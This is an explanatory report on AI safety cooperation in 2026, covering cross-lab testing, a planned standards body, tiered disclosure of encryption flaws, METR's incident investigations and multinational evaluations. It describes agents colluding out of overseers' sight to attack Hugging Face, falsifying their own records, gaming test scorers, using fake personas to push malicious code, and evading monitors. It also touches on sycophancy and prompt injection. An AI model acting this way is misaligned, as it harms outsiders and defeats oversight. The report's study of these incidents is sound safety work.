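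Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's message conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong.

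In the comparison, Anthropic described cases in which GPT-4.1 and its own Claude Opus 4 at first challenged a simulated user who seemed delusional or manic, but later endorsed some of the user's worrying decisions. Users had reported similar behaviour from ChatGPT that spring. Because models from two developers had the same problem, it was unlikely to come from one company's mistake, and other developers had good reason to look for it.

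A company that tests a rival's model has a motive to make it look bad, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is more convincing than its criticism of GPT-4.1, which is best weighed against the transcripts. The tests could also be unfair unintentionally. OpenAI warned that the results did not allow exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models much better and had different access to the other's. A test that Anthropic had refined on Claude for a year might miss faults peculiar to GPT-4.1, or count an unfamiliar style as a fault.

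The exercise covered only released models, so neither company learned about dangers in the other's unreleased ones. The results also came late. By the time Anthropic published its criticism of GPT-4o, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

At about the time of the tests, Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told TechCrunch that he wanted such collaboration to happen more regularly. The companies called the exercise a pilot but announced no timetable for further rounds. Only further rounds that repeat some of the same tests could show whether either company had fixed the faults its rival found.

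### The planned standards body

In July 2026, three leading AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were each proposing a body to set standards for frontier models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three wanted such a body to certify compliance and limit access to systems it considered too dangerous, but they disagreed about whether the government alone should have the final say.

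On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to restrain development of the most advanced systems. Three days later, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that talks about a standards body had begun before the essay.

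Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI safety group that they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they then went ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had been reported by early December.

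The planned body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report incidents, specify how they should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article based on The Information's reporting. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some planners doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

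Common standards could help even without new discoveries, because developers have not yet adopted one another's best practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores measure written promises rather than conduct, and another panel might have marked the policies differently, but the gap is too large for marking alone to explain.

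Copying would help much less with unknown risks, because most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified before. Some policies also judged a company's risks relative to its competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry. A standards body could prevent this by setting a fixed minimum, but it could also make a low common level the official standard.

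The main objection is that the companies would be regulating themselves. Their model is FINRA, the organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. But the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves its rules, and the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join. The planned authority would have neither government oversight nor compulsory membership. If it told OpenAI to delay a model, OpenAI could refuse or leave, unless the members had signed contracts with serious penalties. Stan reports that the companies had not specified any enforcement powers, and that Bill Gates had recently called self-regulation insufficient for AI.

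Smaller developers worry that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which would help decide which models need assessment and what an assessment requires, could easily choose tests that only large companies can afford. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would become a barrier to entry. According to 李, planners did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models, though their models could qualify later. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern.

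The White House has since endorsed self-regulation. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with President Trump that centres on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The planned authority could set a common standard for those audits, but the government has not given it the power to punish a company that fails one.

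### Telling different audiences different amounts

A company can share what it knows about risks through tiered disclosure, giving each audience as much detail as that audience can use and withholding what would mainly help an attacker.

Jackson and colleagues discuss this for risk models, which break a possible disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. In an invented attack on a hospital, a criminal has to get into the network, avoid detection for a week, and lock the patient records. Without AI, the chances of success at each step are 50%, 10% and 40%, so the whole attack succeeds 2% of the time. If an AI system raises the chance of avoiding detection to 30%, the attack succeeds 6% of the time.

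The public could learn that AI may triple the success rate of such attacks, mainly by making intruders harder to notice. Hospitals could respond by improving their monitoring. Other developers and trusted evaluators could see the full sequence of steps, to test whether their own models help with it. A government agency could also see the evidence behind the 30% figure, including which detection software the AI system evaded and how.

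Workshop participants supported sharing general findings broadly and restricting access to detailed scenarios and numbers. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its exact figures, which tend to be more sensitive and specific to one setting. In the example, a rival developer needs to know that avoiding detection is the step to test, but has little use for a figure measured on another developer's system.

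Participants also asked who is liable if a company discloses a danger before anyone has a remedy. They suggested safe harbours, as others have for incident reports. Another problem with tiers is that somebody has to decide who belongs in each. A company could label an embarrassing finding too dangerous to publish, and people in the lowest tier could not check the claim.

### The weaknesses in encryption

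OpenAI and Anthropic faced these choices in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematical problems that encryption relies on, which are meant to be easy to set and extremely hard to solve, rather than in anyone's software. A joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), set out what the companies were willing to reveal.

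| Audience | What it learned |
|---|---|
| People with restricted access at the two companies | The findings and the methods |
| US government | The weaknesses, which the companies say they reported promptly, followed by consultation on what to disclose and when |
| Everyone else | Some current encryption has weaknesses, the new "post-quantum" standards do not share them, and there is no immediate threat |

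The post-quantum standards use different mathematics because their designers wanted them to withstand quantum computers. Organisations were already planning to adopt them, so the public could act on the warning without knowing the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, which systems were weak, or whether both had found the same weaknesses.

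Coordinated disclosure, with its usual 90 days of secrecy, would have suited this case poorly. The encryption has to be replaced rather than patched in an enormous number of browsers, bank systems and devices, many of which will take longer to change than the two companies' own systems. Publishing the method after 90 days would expose everyone who had not finished replacing theirs.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a series of public warnings that were confusing at first. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for upgrades to be sped up immediately, and eight technology companies backed the call.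 The same day, the NSA and two other government offices announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

Part of the trouble was that Monday's attack concerned the new standards, while Wednesday's warning urged people to adopt new standards. Anyone who connected the two could conclude that the replacement was also broken. The joint statement said the findings were unrelated, but it came three days after the NSA's warning. The companies could have said this on Wednesday without helping an attacker. Tiered disclosure protects dangerous details, and it works much better when the first public version includes answers to the obvious questions.

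Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the companies' continued cooperation with the government essential to national security and American commercial leadership, Caputo and colleagues report. In the joint statement, the companies defended the research itself, saying that it shows what a model can do before its release and gives defenders time to act. They also wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were strengthening safeguards to keep those models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

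Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued against slowing such research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses and tell no one. Two companies made discoveries separately within months of each other, which supports her point, though they were using models that few others can match.

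Whether she is right depends on how soon an adversary would find a weakness without the researchers' help. For example, a system might have a weakness that nobody has discovered and already be due for replacement in 24 months. If researchers find the weakness now, their warning cuts the wait for a replacement to eight months, but there is a 10% chance that their method leaks before then.

| Chance per month that an adversary finds it alone | Chance of an attack before replacement, without the research | With the research |
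|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 11% | 14% |

If capable rivals are close behind the American companies, the research makes everyone considerably safer. If the companies are far ahead, a leak from their own laboratories is the larger danger, and a pause is slightly better. Neither the companies nor the NSA can make this estimate well alone, because the NSA probably knows more about what foreign governments can find, while the companies know more about what their next models will be able to do.

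The NSA is also an awkward agency to warn, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years for its own use. Hackers stole its method of exploiting the flaw, and in 2017 criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. This time the agency urged everyone to upgrade, as a defender would. But in their statement the companies mention reporting the weaknesses only to the US government, and banks and hospitals in other countries depend on the same mathematics.

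## Independent assessment and accident investigation inside companies

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had found weaknesses in encryption, the public had to take their word for it. An independent investigator can reduce that dependence by examining the private evidence inside a company and publishing a judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done much of this work so far, always with the company's consent.

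### From private evidence to a public report

The investigator and the company first agree on which questions, dates and models the investigation will cover. They also agree on access, such as whether the investigator may run unreleased models, interview staff, or read transcripts of what an agent wrote and did. The investigator usually shows the company a private report. Before publication, the company can remove trade secrets and other non-public information.

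Suppose an investigator concludes that a company's monitoring misses too many dangerous actions, but the company removes the number missed from the report. Readers learn the conclusion but cannot judge whether "too many" is fair. METR therefore opens its reports by stating whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. Readers then know when evidence is missing, though they still have to trust the investigator who saw it.

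The terms varied considerably across four pieces of work that METR published in 2026.

| Published | Subject | What the evaluators saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents used inside four companies | Internal models and non-public information | Remove its own non-public information or withdraw silently, but not block the report |
| August | The Hugging Face breach | Transcripts, agents' messages and staff | Set the dates, agree the questions and remove non-public information |
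| October | Anthropic's case that the risk from misalignment is low | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or remove any part of it |
| November | How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic | A private risk report and extensive other data | Remove non-public information |

### The Frontier Risk Report

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using for their own work. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Each also explained how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what to disclose, and then published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

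Evaluators usually assess one model around the time of its release. METR assessed whole companies because agents can do harm inside the company developing them long before the public can use them. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the agents often have permissions comparable to those of human employees. METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents' actions.

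METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

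To assess motive, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents knowingly exceeded their task, deceived people, or both. The incidents came from published safety documents, companies' private reports and METR's own tests. One agent designed an attack program that would erase itself after running, and another made a fake screenshot. On the hardest test tasks, agents cheated in 16% of successful runs. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power.

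Like the entries in public registers, the 44 incidents show that several companies' agents behaved this way, but not how often. Companies also chose which private cases to report. The 16% figure is more informative because the evaluators knew how many runs they had examined.

To study what opportunities a model would have to misbehave, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But the software would have raised an alarm almost immediately if it had been able to read the researcher's notes. METR thought models would find it very hard to do the same, because at the time they had to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. That protection would weaken if models learned to plan without writing their reasoning down.

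METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. For example, they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The report also describes the limits of the arrangement. Any company could leave without the public knowing, so the report would have looked the same if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn over a bad result. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusion. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers cannot tell whose monitoring was weakest.

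METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Its risk assessments from October and November covered only Anthropic.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without open internet access. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. On 8 July, agents with impossible tasks began leaving one another messages in an internal system that OpenAI had provided for something else.

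METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

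The agents divided up the work. One acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Their reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined mostly because they thought it would help the group.

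The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers, which was the usual explanation. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check. Because the agents could already produce the answers, hiding them better would not have stopped these agents.

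In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of their actions in their own records. All the cases found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden cases.

OpenAI's technical report explains how the company and Hugging Face established who was responsible for the breach. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company had announced or acted on the link before they compared records.

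### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research arrived that evening, expecting to stay two days. They reported that their data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The return visits increased the investigators' collection from about 285 transcripts to about 1,300. OpenAI had found the first 285 by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that could easily miss agents that had exchanged messages without attacking anyone. To check for gaps in the larger collection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Like capture–recapture,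 this check uses one set of records to find out what another has missed.

The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. It also made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious.

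METR noticed no deliberate lies by GPT-5.6 Sol but was not confident that it would have detected them. A second model from another developer could have checked a sample of the work. But OpenAI would then have had to show its transcripts to a rival's model, and it might well have refused.

The investigators also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the breach. They could read the model's written reasoning, but they could not test whether it would attack again under different circumstances.

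### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day as the independent report. OpenAI's is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The two reports overlap less than a reader might expect, given that they cover the same subject.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
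|---|---|---|
| Period | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Main subject | The break-in, the response and planned fixes | The agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | It might hold material and solutions for the test | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| How well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked | Admits failures and missed signals | Outside the scope |
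| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Describes them | Outside the scope |

The missed signals began weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another test in which agents were exchanging messages, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They shut that system down and made some repairs. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

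OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not understood how significant the messages were. Different employees had seen important parts of the problem, but nobody put those parts together in time. A company can therefore fail to pool what its employees know even when competition and secrecy between firms play no part.

These admissions are damaging, which makes them more credible. But the public knows about the missed signals only because OpenAI chose to describe them. The company hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their work.

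### The UK institute's accident

Government testers also had an accident that month. On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a computer used for cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

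In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

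These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters against cyberattacks to test the models at their most capable. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI admitted that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the test live. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

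AISI and Anthropic each investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, and both published their findings on 23 October. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate (AISI, 2026). Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

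Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also criticised the conduct, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty". But Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from the models detecting that they were being tested. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but that their output more often described the situation as a test.

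A simulation cannot easily settle this, because a model that suspects it is being tested is correct. AISI and Anthropic could still learn more together than separately, because AISI can run the same test on several developers' models, and Anthropic can search its training records and examine the signals inside Claude as it reasons.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had also found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

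In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had returned to points in the Mythos 5 transcript, added stronger clues that the internet was real and let the model continue. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally carried on with its attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to finish the task, and that the company had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

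Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering transcripts for an investigation by METR, before METR had published any results. Anthropic's original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of tests with internet access. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, but found no further case as serious.

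In the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, at least some agents faced a task that they could not complete, or believed they could not complete, within the rules. They kept trying and harmed or targeted outsiders. Forlini reports that OpenAI found 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from the hardest 22%. Because the pattern appeared at three organisations, with models from two developers, one company's test set-up is a much less convincing explanation. Any developer can now check its tests for impossible tasks before giving them to a persistent agent.

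AISI and Anthropic also found that some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to succeed within them, which means impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a plan for investigating cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions. It wants companies to log these cases and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

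Investigators would first establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or cooperated. They would then look for the root cause of the behaviour in the model's training or use. They would also ask whether the agents might have done something worse under other conditions, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

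The Decoder lists the access this would require. Investigators would run the models themselves, interview staff, read complete transcripts and use software to search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, the developer would also retrain the model without part of its training data. If the behaviour then disappeared, that data had probably helped to cause it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first.

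The OpenAI investigation was such a first stage. Six of its seven questions resembled ones in METR's plan, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test had contributed. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope, but OpenAI's report contains a promising lead. The research model behind most of the attack was in training during the weeks when agents could already use an unintended message board, and it may have learned there that secret cooperation is rewarded. Someone with access to the training records could test this by checking whether agents that used the board scored higher.

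Even investigators with good access may not find a clear answer. Anthropic searched its own training data and found no single root cause for Claude's biased reasoning. The behaviour appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced the behaviour.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for eight weeks, with a possible extension. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with METR. These terms are much closer to METR's plan than those it had at OpenAI.

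### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Before anything goes wrong, an investigator can also check a company's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. A reviewer can therefore accept the conclusion while rejecting some of the reasons for it.

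Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did roughly that for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

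In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, despite weaknesses in parts of the argument. The October verdict is less reassuring about the future. If models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each new model needs a new assessment.

The October reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

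METR had far more access for its next assessment, but readers could see much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

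Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same. But because the material was withheld, greater access did not give the public much more evidence. A second evaluator could read the hidden material and say whether it supports METR's conclusions, without publishing any of it. That would be particularly useful here because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

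METR can still publish a disagreement, as it did in a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

### Whether an invited investigator is independent

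Critics doubt that METR can hold companies to account. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges points out that a financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw.

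The Hugging Face investigation gives critics further grounds for concern. OpenAI chose the dates, and the agreed scope left out its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private report had contained more than 100, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. METR admits that its researchers worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. That worry affected their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

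There is also good evidence that these assessments can be independent. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the computing credits. OpenAI supplied more data when the investigators found gaps, and the final report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly joining an attack. The October review criticised Anthropic even though Anthropic could have blocked it. But these examples all come from published reports, and the silent-exit option in the Frontier Risk Report shows how an unfavourable assessment might never become public.

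METR's terms at Anthropic have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff desks, company computers and almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This addresses part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

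When Amodei proposed embedding evaluators, he compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison, and the objection is sound as far as power is concerned. A bank cannot dismiss its regulator, but METR depends on companies to keep inviting it, and they can carry on without it.

GovAI's proposal to require independent investigations of serious incidents would change that balance. It would work only if the investigator could also choose the dates and questions, and the company could impose limits only to protect genuine secrets. At OpenAI, such an investigator could have started with the alert of 27 June and asked why nobody stopped the test.

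## Common tests run by several institutions

METR's investigations describe one company's agents in great detail, but they cannot show whether another company's agents behave worse. Comparing them requires giving all the agents the same tasks under the same conditions and counting the results the same way.

Figures from separate tests are hard to compare. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited how often 22 models cheated on 23 hacking tasks, for example by looking up the solution online, and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. An earlier NIST audit had found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the gap comes from the audits' different denominators. The 22 models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so passes that involved cheating made up 15.4% of all runs and 37.1% of successful ones.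 The rest of the gap could come from the models, the tasks or the definition of cheating, and the percentages alone do not show which.

Common tests can also expose mistakes in the testing. When two teams get different scores from the same test on the same model, they have a reason to compare their software.

### The network of government institutes

In November 2024 several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting the American institute hosted in San Diego in December 2025. The UK took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union,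 France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found three published joint tests by November 2026.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 (language tests) | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, in the tests on fraud and leaks |
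| Tasks | School arithmetic, reading, general knowledge | Requests involving crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks | Agents facing fraud, data leaks and hacking tasks |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with reruns by Australia and Japan | Singapore and the UK, with further runs by Australia, the EU, France and South Korea |

In the pilot, three institutes gave Llama the same arithmetic problems. Each first showed it eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Llama scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software extracted each answer and how much text it let the model write.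 A model that runs out of space before it states its answer gets no credit, even if its arithmetic is correct. Singapore would have had little reason to doubt its first score if it had tested alone. After the correction, its score rose to 96.2%.

Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3% in the UK to 82.7% in the US because the testers put in different amounts of effort. The US team let the model reason and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Such differences matter much more in a test for dangerous abilities, because a tester who makes little effort could report that a model lacks an ability it has.

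### Where the judges disagreed

The second exercise checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore collected 699 prompts, and the institutes translated them into up to nine languages. Native speakers then judged whether each answer was acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, although English did worse than the others on privacy. The weakest results were for jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

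Translation also caused faults in the tests. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts were meant to get the model to infringe copyright, including one about T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". Eliot died in 1965 and his Canadian copyright had expired by 2016, so a helpful answer to that prompt broke no law.

A third language model also judged every answer, which let the institutes measure how far an automatic judge can replace people. The automatic judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreements were over answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information, where the automatic judge treated the warning as sufficient.

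The third exercise tested agents, and the automatic judges did worse than before. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, such as reading a file that contains hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. On average, the two judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of the results. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and usually more lenient than people. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classed the request as harmless.

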